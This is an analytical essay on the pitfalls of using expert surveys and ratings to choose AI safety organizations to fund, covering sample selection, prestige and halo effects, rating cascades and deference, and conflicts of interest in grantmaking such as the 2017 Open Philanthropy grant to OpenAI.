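Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought the survey mostly amplified voices that were already prominent. He said the organizers invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, encouraged them to read memos by some of the best-known proponents of those ideas, then polled them and presented the answers as the opinions of "leaders and key thinkers" in the field. Several widely read memos had argued for more attention to AI-enabled human takeover, the problem that ranked first in the survey. Kulveit found the results useful in some ways, but guessed that the invited group represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

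He had a simpler explanation for the low score for misaligned AI. Some attendees might have thought they could ask for more effort on every problem, while others assumed the total effort was fixed and so had to score some problems lower. The second group might choose to cut effort on the problem that already received the most, even if they thought it very important.

One of the organizers accepted part of the criticism. The organizer agreed that the event selected for a certain outlook, which seemed fair for a meeting about existential risk. Some talks and popular memos had indeed stressed AI-enabled takeover, and some people had read the memos before answering. But the organizer gave three reasons to think the influence was smaller than Kulveit implied:

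- The organizers recommended some memos at the start, but soon ordered them by attendees' votes. Memos about risks from aligned AI, such as a takeover by its owners, received many votes, while some of the recommended ones received fewer.
- Disagreement about how the field spent its resources had helped to prompt the survey, so many attendees had probably considered the question already.
- Many had probably answered before engaging with the memos or seeing the full agenda, though the organizer didn't have full data on this.

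The organizer also thought the results showed a wide range of views among leaders, rather than a single position.

Another commenter said the organizer had missed Kulveit's point, because many people who care about existential risk don't belong to the circles the summit drew on. The commenter listed five groups:

- people close to MIRI
- people close to Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI
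- academic machine learning researchers
- people who study the risks from many AI systems interacting with one another and with society, among whom the commenter counted both Kulveit and themselves
- people close to Anthropic, who tend to be more positive about racing to build advanced AI

An attendee thought that about two and a half of the five were "decently" represented. The commenter suggested a harder test of checking whether the organizers had invited each group's strongest critics of the consensus. These might be Eliezer Yudkowsky and Oliver Habryka for MIRI's circle, and Dan Hendrycks for academic machine learning. The commenter guessed that the summit would do moderately well on this test, but also thought that any gathering of that size would include too many people who weren't really leaders for its average to represent "AI safety leaders".

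Kulveit's guess of 30% lets us estimate how much the selection could matter. At the summit, 73% of respondents wanted more effort on AI-enabled takeover. If 40% of the other people in the field agreed, support across the whole field would be about 50%. It could range from 22% if nobody else agreed to 92% if everyone else did. The survey can't narrow this range because it didn't include the others.

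The organizer's point about votes is a weak defense, because people chosen for a shared outlook would naturally vote for memos that expressed it. The point about timing is stronger, and the organizers may be able to check it by comparing answers from before and after the memos appeared, if the survey software recorded when each person answered. Even a large difference wouldn't show that the later answers were worse, since the memos might contain good arguments. But attendees who had just read several strong cases for one problem, and few for the alternatives, would have learned mostly about that problem.

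The summit probably also selected for short timelines. As another commenter pointed out, people who think AGI is far away have less reason to devote their careers to AI safety, so few of them become leaders in the field. The median of 2033 therefore reflects who chooses this work as well as what they have learned from it.

### Whom the organizers know

CEA had a similar problem in 2023, when its staff members Justen, Base and Li surveyed AI safety experts for another event, the Meta Coordination Forum. They invited 54 people from organizations including OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and Redwood Research, and 19 (35%) answered. This response rate was more than three times that of the survey by O'Brien and colleagues.

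Most respondents thought that engaging with effective altruism improved people's work on AI safety. Justen and colleagues warned that CEA was less likely to know experts who thought the opposite. They advised readers to treat the results as the views of experts well known to experienced CEA employees, not of the whole field. O'Brien and colleagues built a broader list from published papers, but a smaller share of the people on it replied.

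MIRI's place in two other projects shows how much the pool of experts can vary. According to *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, Rob Bensinger sent an earlier survey on existential risk from AI to about 117 people, and 44 answered. He contacted two groups directly, one of which was MIRI's research team. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts for FAR.AI, but none were from MIRI or held similar views. He had approached some MIRI staff, but none were available. Many of his interviewees criticized MIRI, and he acknowledged that he hadn't had much chance to include its side.

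McLean chose people for their seniority and for a range of opinions and backgrounds, but also for how easily he could reach them. He asked them which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk most, and told them to answer from their own understanding without deferring to others. The interviewees were most excited about interpretability, evaluations and governance research. He found the field more divided than an outsider might think. Interviews are good at revealing why people hold their views, but they don't produce reliable counts. If seven of the 17 mentioned an idea, the other ten may have disagreed with it or not thought to bring it up.

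The organizer's interests more obviously affected a set of polls in July 2026. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) invited EA Forum readers to react to 15 statements in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*. All three work for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings. A panel of 14 researchers had already responded privately to all but one statement. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* reports that the public polls drew 1,444 votes, or about 96 per statement.

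One statement was that, at the margin, work on s-risks from AI (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) was more important than work on existential risks. On a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree), the panel averaged +1.2 and the public −1.2. A commenter counted about seven of the 14 panelists as working mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, or as unusually focused on suffering, and said nobody would claim that close to half of core alignment researchers worked on such things. CaML agreed that the panel leaned that way but thought people who knew the subject well were a useful reference point.

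The wording was also unclear. One reader told Brazilek and colleagues that, depending on the definitions, his answers could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Another changed an answer considerably after realizing what the question meant. In CaML's results, an unsure respondent could also look the same as one who had thought carefully and chosen a middle answer.

### From an agenda to an organization

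These surveys rank research areas, problems and kinds of work. None of them asked alignment researchers to score named AI safety organizations. The nearest thing is the choice that AE Studio's alignment respondents made about where to send their $40:

| Organization | Researchers who chose it |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | 37 |
| MATS | 26 |
| FAR.AI | 11 |
| Center for AI Safety | 8 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 6 |
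| Catalyze Impact | 5 |

About two-thirds of these 93 people chose AI Safety Camp or MATS, both of which train new researchers. Asking where to send a small sum is close to a donor's question, and it avoids differences in how people use a rating scale. But people from AI Safety Camp, MATS and FAR.AI took the survey, so some may have chosen their own employer or a program they had attended. The result also shows only first choices, so an organization that everybody considered second best would have received nothing.

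Otherwise, a donor has to work out what an agenda's score implies about an organization that pursues it. The first difficulty is deciding which score applies. Researchers at Redwood Research developed AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they try to escape human control. O'Brien and colleagues placed AI control in an area that ranked 15th, with four raters, but noted that it overlaps with monitoring AI agents, which ranked fourth, with nine raters. Redwood's work could therefore look very good or outstanding, depending on which area it is assigned to.

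Broad labels are even less reliable. Interpretability was one of the two favorites in AE Studio's survey, but O'Brien and colleagues divided it into several areas, which received very different scores. Testing and applying interpretability methods ranked 13th out of 76, while analyzing the individual features and circuits inside a neural network ranked 60th, with some of the sharpest disagreement in the survey. Two organizations that both say they do interpretability could therefore deserve quite different scores, even if their staff were equally good.

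The organizations' staff may also not be equally good. Suppose agenda P is worth 20 units of good per dollar with an average team and agenda Q is worth 16. If P's team is half as productive as average and Q's is twice as productive, P's team produces 10 units per dollar and Q's produces 32. A donor who followed the agenda ranking would choose the wrong organization, because the teams differ much more than the agendas do. The promise scores can't show how common this is, because they combine levels of agreement and don't measure amounts of good.

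The ranking also doesn't account for how much money an organization already has. In early 2025, O'Brien and colleagues asked what another $10 million would achieve in a whole area. Coefficient Giving's staff have since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood alone.

The donor choosing between an interpretability group and one that drafts AI legislation gets even less help from these surveys. O'Brien and colleagues and AE Studio asked respondents to compare kinds of technical research, so neither ranking covers legislative work. The summit's attendees favored policy work over technical research, which is mild evidence for the legislative group if she trusts the sample. But they were judging policy work in general, so she still wouldn't know whether this group writes bills that legislators want to pass, or whether those bills would make anyone safer.

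## Prestige, halo effects and deference among raters

A donor might get past these difficulties by finding six experts who will score both organizations by name. If all six prefer the interpretability group, the donor can't tell from the scores why they do. They may each have studied its work and liked it. But the group may have a famous founder, whose name made its papers look better than they are. The experts may have admired one paper and assumed that the group was well managed too. Or one expert may have formed an opinion and the other five had heard it.

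### What a famous name adds

In 2017 WSDM, a computer science conference on web search, randomly split its reviewers into two groups and hid authors' names from one of them. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes the experiment. Nearly all of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group. The researchers then checked whether a well-known name or institution made a favorable review more likely when reviewers could see names, after adjusting for how much the other group had liked the paper.

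| What the reviewer could see | Odds of a favorable review multiplied by | A 30% chance would become |
|---|---|---|
| A famous author | 1.63 | 41% |
| A top university | 1.58 | 40% |
| Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 2.10 | 47% |

These figures may overstate the effect. The adjustment for quality relied on two reviewers per paper, and the correlation between such reviewers' scores was only 0.38. If famous authors write better papers in ways this rough measure misses, their papers would do better with reviewers who could see names, even if those reviewers ignored the names. Reviewers also requested the papers they wanted to review, and those who could see names slightly favored papers from top universities and companies, so a lab's admirers may have been more likely to review its papers.

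Earlier experiments had mixed results. In one described by Tomkins and colleagues, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at an economics journal to reviewers who either could or couldn't see the authors' names. Hiding the names made no significant difference to authors from the top or bottom institutions, but authors from middle-ranked institutions did better when reviewers could see their names.

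Two researchers resubmitted 12 published papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names from obscure institutions. Three were recognized, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. This is weak evidence of prestige bias, though people often cite it as proof. A journal that rejects 80% of submissions, using reviewers who seldom agree, would be expected to reject about seven of any nine papers.

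In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) ran a much cleaner test by sending out one new paper under different authors' names. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. The table covers the 313 reviewers whose invitation didn't name an author, so the name can't have affected who agreed to take part.

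| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance, with minor changes at most |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Everyone read the same paper, and the gap is far too large to be chance, so the name must have caused it. An earlier trial, which used an invented study under the names of two past presidents of a surgeons' academy, found an effect in the same direction. But Huber and colleagues tested only one paper at one journal. Few AI safety organizations differ in fame as much as a Nobel laureate and a novice, so the effect on a typical pair of organizations is probably smaller.

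It can be reasonable for a reviewer to trust a laureate, because past success is evidence of ability. That evidence matters more for a grant proposal than for a finished paper, because nobody can inspect work that doesn't exist yet. But a donor who uses the reviewer's rating may count the same evidence twice. If a group's work deserves a 6 and its founder's record justifies one extra point, a sensible rater gives it a 7. If the donor assumes the 7 reflects only the work and adds another point for the founder, she ends up with an 8.

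### Does winning one grant help to win the next?

A grant can also confer prestige. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants who narrowly won a €250,000 Dutch grant for researchers who had recently finished a PhD with applicants who narrowly missed it. Luck largely decides who lands on which side of the cutoff, so the two groups should have been about equally able. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much money in later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. The winners hadn't published more or earned more citations in the meantime.

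Narrow losers did worse later partly because fewer of them applied, so reviewers favoring past winners can't explain the whole difference. For one later grant, 59% of the narrow winners applied and 26% won it, compared with 40% and 10% of the narrow losers. The success rates among applicants were therefore about 44% and 25%. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won, which is still below the winners' 26%. In this program, at least, the earlier win seems to have helped in ways other than encouraging people to apply.

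Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) conducted a much larger replication, covering more than 100,000 applications to 14 programs in Europe and North America, and found a smaller effect. Near the cutoff, 20% of early winners and 18% of early losers won later funding, a gap of two percentage points compared with 16 in the Dutch study. The balance of causes also differed. Previous winners applied more often, but reviewers did not consistently score them higher.

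If AI safety works similarly, a first grant matters more because it keeps an organization going than because it impresses later raters. A group that narrowly misses its first grant may close or stop applying, and donors choosing among the remaining groups will never see what it might have done. The first funder's choices then look better than they were, because only the groups it picked have a track record.

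### When one good impression raises every score

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that army officers' ratings of their men for physique, intelligence, leadership and character were much more strongly correlated than he thought the real qualities could be. An officer who thought well of a soldier in general seemed to rate him higher on every quality, an effect Thorndike called a halo.

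The effect is hard to prove from ratings alone, because good qualities often do go together. A well-led lab may really produce better research, in which case a rater who gives it high scores for both is right. Huber and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because all the reviewers judged the same paper, with the same figures and tables. They also answered six separate questions about the paper, and the answers to all six were more favorable when Smith's name was on it. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were more inclined to agree that the data supported the conclusions, and even that the figures and tables were appropriate.

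Raters in surveys of university departments may know little about what they are scoring. For its 1995 study of American doctoral programs, the National Research Council typically asked each professor to rate 50 programs in their own field, using lists of each program's faculty. *Reputation and Data Presentation*, a later National Academies review of the method, reports that most raters recognized at most one or two names in most programs. Yet programs that scored well for the quality of their faculty's research also tended to score well for how effectively they trained students. It interprets this as a sign that raters knew little about the training and were judging it from the list of names.

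The ratings correlated strongly with other signs of quality. But *Department Rankings*, by Miller, Tien and Peebler, drew on several analyses of the political science results and concluded that three factors dominated the rankings: the size of the faculty, the number of PhDs it produced and the reputation of the whole university.

An expert who rates an AI safety organization may have met only two of its researchers and read one of its papers. Size could help, because a rater is more likely to have met someone from a group of 50 than from a group of five. The risk of error is greatest for qualities the expert has never observed. If an organization deserves an 8 for research and a 3 for management, a rater who has seen only the research might give it an 8 and a 7, for an average of 7.5 instead of 5.5. A donor paying for the organization to expand most needs to know about its management, and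 the rater would have unintentionally hidden the problem from her.

### How a few early opinions become a consensus

A published rating can influence later ones. In *The U.S. News & World Report College Rankings*, Bastedo and Bowman found that a college's published ranking affected how senior administrators at other colleges later rated it, whether or not the college had changed.

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how deferring to earlier raters can go wrong even if everybody reasons perfectly. In a simple version of their model, an organization is equally likely to be good or bad, and raters decide one after another whether to endorse it. Each rater privately studies the organization and reaches a conclusion that is right two times in three. Each also sees what earlier raters decided, but not why. A rater who finds the evidence evenly balanced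 flips a coin.

1. The first rater has nothing else to go on, so she follows her own conclusion.
2. The second rater does the same if he agrees with her. If he disagrees, the two conclusions cancel out and he flips a coin.
3. If both have endorsed the organization, the third rater endorses it whatever she thinks. The first endorsement makes the odds 2 to 1 that the organization is good. The second adds less, because it may have been a coin flip, but it raises the odds to 2.5 to 1. Her own doubts would count 2 to 1 the other way, which still leaves the odds slightly in the organization's favor.
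4. The fourth rater knows that the third would have endorsed it anyway, so he learns nothing from her decision and faces the same choice she did. So does everybody after him.

The same thing happens in reverse if the first two raters reject the organization. If they disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third rater is in the same position as the first.

For a good organization, the chance that the first two raters both endorse it is 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2), or 5/9. The chance that they both reject it is 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2), or 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they split, and the process begins again with the same probabilities. A herd is therefore right five times for every two times it is wrong, however many people join it:

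| Who decides | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| One rater | 67% |
| A herd of any size | 71% |
| A majority of 3 independent raters | 74% |
| A majority of 11 independent raters | 88% |

Three people who vote without hearing each other's opinions are more likely to reach the right verdict than a thousand who announce theirs in turn. The larger group is also much more misleading, because it looks unanimous. If 11 raters all endorsed an organization, the odds that it was good would be 2,048 to 1 if they had decided independently, but 2.5 to 1 if they had decided in sequence.

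Real raters can avoid this kind of herding by explaining their verdicts. In the model, the third rater's doubts are lost because nobody hears them, but a colleague who says "I endorsed it, but the main experiment worries me" passes them on. One better-informed rater can also be enough to break a herd. A later rater whose private judgment was right three times in four would trust her own doubts, because their odds of 3 to 1 outweigh the herd's 2.5 to 1. A mistaken consensus is therefore most likely to last where raters share verdicts without reasons, and where nobody is much better informed than the rest or confident enough to say so.

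### Do experts change their scores to match?

In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues tested how far real reviewers defer. They had 277 faculty members from seven American medical schools judge 47 proposals for early-stage biomedical research. Each reviewer scored a proposal alone, then saw scores attributed to other, anonymous reviewers and could revise their own. The researchers had made up the scores they showed, so a reviewer who moved toward them was deferring to invented opinions.

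The economics blog Marginal Revolution answered the title question of its 2019 post *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* with "Not so much". Some reviewers did revise their scores, though. According to Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*, women were 13.9% more likely than men to change a score, and very highly cited reviewers changed theirs 24% less often than other people. Teplitskiy said that taking other experts' opinions into account was generally good, but that the difference between groups was worrying.

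Uneven deference can shift a panel's result even if nobody has learned anything. If a famous rater sticks to an 8 for an organization and a junior colleague moves from 4 to 6 after hearing it, their average rises from 6 to 7 and they appear to agree more than before. This is one reason to be careful about convergence after discussion, like that of Sempere's six researchers when they reconsidered their estimates of AI safety grants. The medical reviewers saw only numbers from strangers. AI safety raters often know who gave the other score and may respect that person, so they could well defer more.

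### What is known about AI safety

No one appears to have run an experiment on prestige or halo effects in ratings of AI safety organizations. The reasons to worry about these effects come from other fields, and the WSDM experiment is the closest in subject. There is some direct evidence on deference, but most of it is about AI timelines and comes from people's own accounts of whom they defer to.

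Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that only a small fraction of the people who talked about their AI timelines had worked them out for themselves. If so, people might be treating each other's views as independent evidence when they all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Clarke asked readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong to name the three people they deferred to most on timelines, and 91 replied. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher then at Open Philanthropy who had written a report on when transformative AI might arrive.

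The answers were more varied than Clarke had expected, and more people than expected claimed to have their own view. This is some evidence against the fear that a handful of people supply the whole field's opinions. But anyone could respond, and people with their own views may have been more eager to, because people in these circles take some pride in having one. Respondents who named somebody less prominent may also have been following Cotra indirectly. One commenter admitted that Cotra's forecast and that of another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had largely shaped even what they thought was their own view.

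Timelines affect how people rate agendas, so adopting someone else's timelines can lead a rater to similar ratings. If an outside rater and a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy both rely on Cotra's forecast and mark down slow theoretical work because of it, the rater's low score does little to confirm the grantmaker's. People may even defer to a consensus that doesn't exist, since AE Studio found that alignment researchers wrongly thought most of their colleagues expected AGI within five years. Kulveit made a related complaint that memos had primed the leaders surveyed at the 2026 summit.

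Funders also rely on one another's judgment, sometimes by design. A researcher who receives some of the Open Philanthropy money that FAR.AI passes on has the support of two respected organizations, but the expert who nominated the researcher may have done most of the assessing. Matching pledges can have a similar effect. If a $200,000 pledge from SFF attracts $200,000 from donors who give because SFF approved the project, the recipient has several backers, but perhaps only SFF evaluated the project closely. Open Philanthropy warned that some donors overestimated how deeply it had investigated the organizations it supported through its committee.

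These cases show that funding can follow an earlier judgment, but not how often a funder backs an organization mainly because another funder did. Grant announcements rarely give enough detail to tell. Funders don't always rely on one another's judgment. In 2015, for example, Open Philanthropy checked the Future of Life Institute's applications itself.

### When it makes sense to defer

Deferring to someone better informed is often the right thing to do. Suppose a donor's verdicts on technical work are right 60% of the time and an advisor's are right 80% of the time. If they disagree about an organization that was equally likely to be good or bad, the advisor's verdict counts 4 to 1 in one direction and the donor's counts 1.5 to 1 in the other. The advisor is then right 73% of the time, so the donor should follow the advice. Most raters are in her position for most of the field, because nobody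 has time to study 70 technical organizations. Going along with the majority is also a safeguard when one person acting alone could do harm, as in the unilateralist's curse.

Clarke accepts much of this deference and mainly wants people to be open about it. In one model answer in Clarke's post, the speaker admits to simply following Cotra because she "seems to have thought the most about it", so a listener knows not to count the speaker's forecast as a second opinion. Clarke also sees some benefit in different groups working from different assumptions about timelines, because the field then doesn't stake everything on one forecast. After the survey, Clarke thought it an open question whether it was good for so many people to have their own views.

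Much of the disagreement goes away if people separate what they report from what they act on. In the cascade, the third rater was right to endorse the organization, because that gave her the best chance of a correct answer. But she didn't mention her doubts, which was a mistake from everyone else's point of view. If she had said that her own reading was unfavorable but that two colleagues' endorsements had outweighed it, she would have lost nothing, and the fourth rater would have had a third opinion to work with.

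A donor therefore has to count independent assessments, not endorsements. Suppose five people recommend an organization, but four are relying on the fifth, a specialist who is right 80% of the time. The odds that the organization is good are 4 to 1. If all five were equally expert and had judged it separately, the odds would be 1,024 to 1. The donor can distinguish these cases by asking each person what they examined themselves and whose opinion they had already heard. An endorsement from someone who relied on another's judgment still has some value, because that person chose whom to trust and would probably have objected to an obvious flaw. But it doesn't show that anyone else has looked closely at the work.

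## Raters with a stake in the result

An expert who has looked closely at an organization's work often has ties to the people who did it. She may have worked with them, live with one of them, or be competing with them for a grant. Each of these is a conflict of interest, meaning a personal, financial or professional stake in the result. Her rating may still be right, but she has a reason to raise or lower it that has nothing to do with the organization's merit, and a donor can't see that reason in the score.

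### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, six months after giving MIRI $500,000, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

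At the end of its explanation of the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its own technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with a group trying to build transformative AI, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the best candidates, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". Two of the four advisors who had reviewed MIRI's papers the year before, Amodei and Christiano, now worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also talked to other AI labs and safety organizations, and it didn't say how much weight it gave to Amodei's and Christiano's views.

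They were right that OpenAI would matter, since it became one of the leading AI companies. It was much harder to judge whether $30 million and a board seat would make it safer. Nobody could easily check the answer, so loyalty to a housemate could influence it more.

Open Philanthropy counted the existing relationships as an advantage because they would help the two organizations communicate. That may well be true, but an outside donor should still have treated the grant as a decision among people who already trusted one another, and therefore as weaker evidence in OpenAI's favor than $30 million from a stranger. The planned follow-up had a similar weakness. After three years, Open Philanthropy intended to ask whether its involvement was making OpenAI a more positive force for safety, which would have required it to assess its own director's work on OpenAI's board.

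### Other stakes in a small field

Sharing a funder can also bias a rater. SFF had recently recommended grants to most of the publicly named organizations on the outside panel it consults. A panel member that criticizes a project the organizers like might worry about its own next grant.

Two of SFF's recommenders in 2025 led MIRI, which received money in the same round. SFF bars recommenders from funding applicants with whom they have a conflict of interest, but a selfish recommender could still try to help her own organization through her ratings of its rivals for the money. Because recommenders take turns spending, she might do better to praise those rivals than to mark them down.

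Suppose Ann and Bob have $100,000 each, and Bob wants the first $100,000 to go to a rival of Ann's organization and the next $100,000 to go to her organization. If Ann ignores the rival, Bob gives it all his money and her organization gets nothing. If she puts the rival first too, each of them pays half, and Bob has $50,000 left for her organization. Nothing suggests that MIRI's leaders did this, but the rule against funding one's own organization doesn't remove the temptation.

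A rater who works at an AI company may favor organizations that help her employer and mark down those that want to restrict it. For example, Epoch AI's impact report printed a reply from a Google DeepMind scientist whose company used one of Epoch AI's methods. He was well placed to judge whether the method was useful, but its usefulness to his company also gave him a reason to want Epoch AI to continue. Funders can have financial stakes too. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, took part in an early $124 million funding round for Anthropic.

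Raters may also have spent years on their own research agenda. Christiano was developing a rival to MIRI's approach when he reviewed its papers in 2016, yet he tended to like its work more than the other advisors did. A rater's stake doesn't always bias a rating in the expected direction, so a donor can't correct for it just by adding or subtracting a point.

### What funders do about conflicts

In SFF's 2021 round, recommenders looked through the list of applicants and declared their conflicts of interest, which the whole group then voted on. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant, but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and couldn't fund it. This didn't necessarily reduce the applicant's funding much, because any other recommender who was keen enough could still fund it.

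Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender in that round, listed ten things that would help an organization get money, whether or not he approved of them. One was to "associate with insiders without generating clear conflicts of interest". Recommenders had little time and often relied on whether they knew and trusted an applicant. A friendly acquaintance on the panel could argue for an organization and fund it, unless they had declared a conflict of interest.

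In 2019, managers at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) described possible conflicts of interest, their own or a colleague's, in spreadsheet comments beside the applications. The other managers then decided whether the manager in question should vote, and up to then they had always agreed with that manager's own view. If a conflicted vote affected the result, the fund described the conflict in its public explanation. It sometimes added a second opinion from a manager with weaker ties.

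Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, published a draft of more detailed rules in *Request for Feedback* (2020). EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, later wrote a stricter internal policy under which managers with a significant conflict would normally not discuss or vote on the grant.

| Manager's tie to the applicant | 2020 draft | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Current romantic partner | Recusal | Recusal by default |
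| Housemate | Public disclosure | Recusal by default |
| Close friend | Disclosure | Recusal by default |
| Ordinary friend | Nothing required | Depends on the risk of bias |

Under the later policy, managers with a conflict of interest were also supposed to remove their own access to the evaluation document, without reading it, so that colleagues could write freely. The managers didn't have to say what kind of relationship caused the conflict.

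Habryka's draft was unusually specific about romantic relationships. Some readers thought this would put donors off. He replied that more than half of the clearest abuses of power he had seen from conflicts of interest came from such relationships, and that vaguely worded policies had failed to deal with them.

### The argument over recusal

Several readers of *Request for Feedback* thought the draft was too lax. One saw little downside in making managers with conflicts of interest step aside, because they could still tell the other managers what they knew, and the others would have to investigate for themselves.

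Habryka disagreed. For most grants, he said, only one or two managers knew enough to judge the project, and they were also the most likely to have a conflict of interest. The managers worked part-time and couldn't spend more than about an hour together on each grant. In his experience, managers who recused themselves also stopped making the case for the project, so good grants failed. If their colleagues instead relied on the conflicted manager's opinion, their votes would reflect trust in that person rather than their own assessment of the project. He preferred to disclose the conflict, seek more references, and usually still take that person's vote into account.

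This defense is reasonable for small grants. The LTFF's grants averaged about $42,000, so paying an outside reviewer $2,000 would have added roughly 5% to the cost of an average grant. The same fee would have added less than 0.01% to the cost of the OpenAI grant. A funder making a grant of that size can afford to pay someone else to learn what the conflicted person knows.

In August 2017, soon after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing its investigators' relevant relationships, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. Investigators still had to report them internally. Open Philanthropy also removed most old disclosures from its website, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. It left a few where people had already discussed the ties publicly or needed to know about them to understand the grant. A donor who finds no disclosure on a grant page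 therefore can't conclude that there was no conflict.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires investigators to update a list of their ties at least once a year, including ties to family, partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and sources of financial support. The legal team then recommends a remedy, which can be disclosing the tie to the people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or removing the investigator from the case. The recommendation depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available, so the rules may be weakest in specialties where few people understand the work and most of them know each other.

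Coefficient Giving also discourages its staff from joining the boards of grantees, because a director's duties to the grantee may clash with evaluating it. An earlier version of its policy, Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, had no section on this. If Karnofsky had investigated the OpenAI grant under the current rules, he would have had to declare his ties, and a colleague might have taken over. But the public rules apply to team members and don't mention outside advisors, who were an important part of the conflict in 2017.

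### What NIH would lose by excluding close reviewers

In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), the economist Danielle Li studied almost 100,000 NIH grant applications to measure the harms and benefits of using reviewers with conflicts of interest. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

Good scientists attract more citations, so applicants with close reviewers might have had better proposals. To account for this, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of close reviewers, but differed in how many of those reviewers were long-serving committee members. Long-serving members of NIH committees have more influence than temporary ones, but the two groups are similar as scientists.

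Li also needed to know how good the rejected proposals were. NIH applicants have often nearly finished the research they propose, and many publish it even if they don't get the grant. She matched proposals with papers on the same topic that came out too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and used citations to those papers to measure the proposals' quality.

One more close reviewer among the long-serving members raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. Li attributed about 0.5 points of this to bias, which was as much as an applicant would gain from a proposal a quarter of a standard deviation better.

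But committees were also better at judging applicants who were close to a long-serving member. For every 100 extra citations the research later earned, the chance of funding rose by about 1.09 points for these applicants and about 0.67 points for others. A weak applicant could therefore do worse with a close reviewer, who was more likely to notice the weakness.

Li then estimated the effect of committees treating these applicants like everybody else, which would remove both the bias and the extra knowledge. About 2.7% of applications would have a different result, and the funded research would produce 2% to 3% fewer citations and publications. Keeping close reviewers therefore had a small advantage. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate the costs of bias".

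Li's estimate doesn't include people whom a biased system discourages from applying. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she gave the example of a student from a minority group or a rural university who sees a "clubby" field and decides not to enter it.

### Would the balance be the same in AI safety?

An expert's advice can be worth having even if she is biased, but only up to a point. Suppose a donor can fund a project run by the expert's friend, which is equally likely to do 10 units of good or none, or a reliable project that does 6. Without advice, she should choose the reliable one. The expert can tell whether her friend's project is good, though not perfectly, and sometimes recommends it even when she thinks it is bad. The table shows the average good done if the donor always follows the expert's advice:

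| How often the expert recommends a project she thinks is bad | Her private judgment is right 80% of the time | Her private judgment is right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| 20% of the time | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 50% of the time | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Always | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The better judge is worth following until she covers for her friend half the time. The weaker judge stops being worth following at 20%.

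Bias is probably a bigger problem in AI safety than in Li's data. NIH barred coauthors, advisors, advisees and close colleagues from discussing an application or voting on it, so Li measured only a milder preference for applicants whose research the reviewer had used. Her results don't show that it is safe to let a housemate or future brother-in-law help decide on a grant. NIH committees also had about 30 reviewers per meeting, who could outvote a biased colleague, whereas a typical Coefficient Giving grant needs the approval of only one person besides the investigator.

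On the other hand, excluding conflicted experts could do more harm in AI safety, because there are fewer people to replace them and much of what they know is private. The harm depends on how much that knowledge improves their judgment. A funder can tolerate a good deal of bias if insiders are much better than outsiders at spotting useful work, but not if they are only slightly better. Li could check the NIH reviewers against later citations, but donors have no comparable measure of whether an AI safety organization reduced risk.

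The bias may also be toward people more than subjects. In the medical school experiment, Boudreau and colleagues hid the applicants' names and found that reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own work. Li's reviewers could see the names, and she defined closeness by whether a reviewer had cited the applicant. Hiding names might therefore reduce favoritism without losing expertise. This would be hard in AI safety, where a reviewer could often recognize a team from a description of its project.

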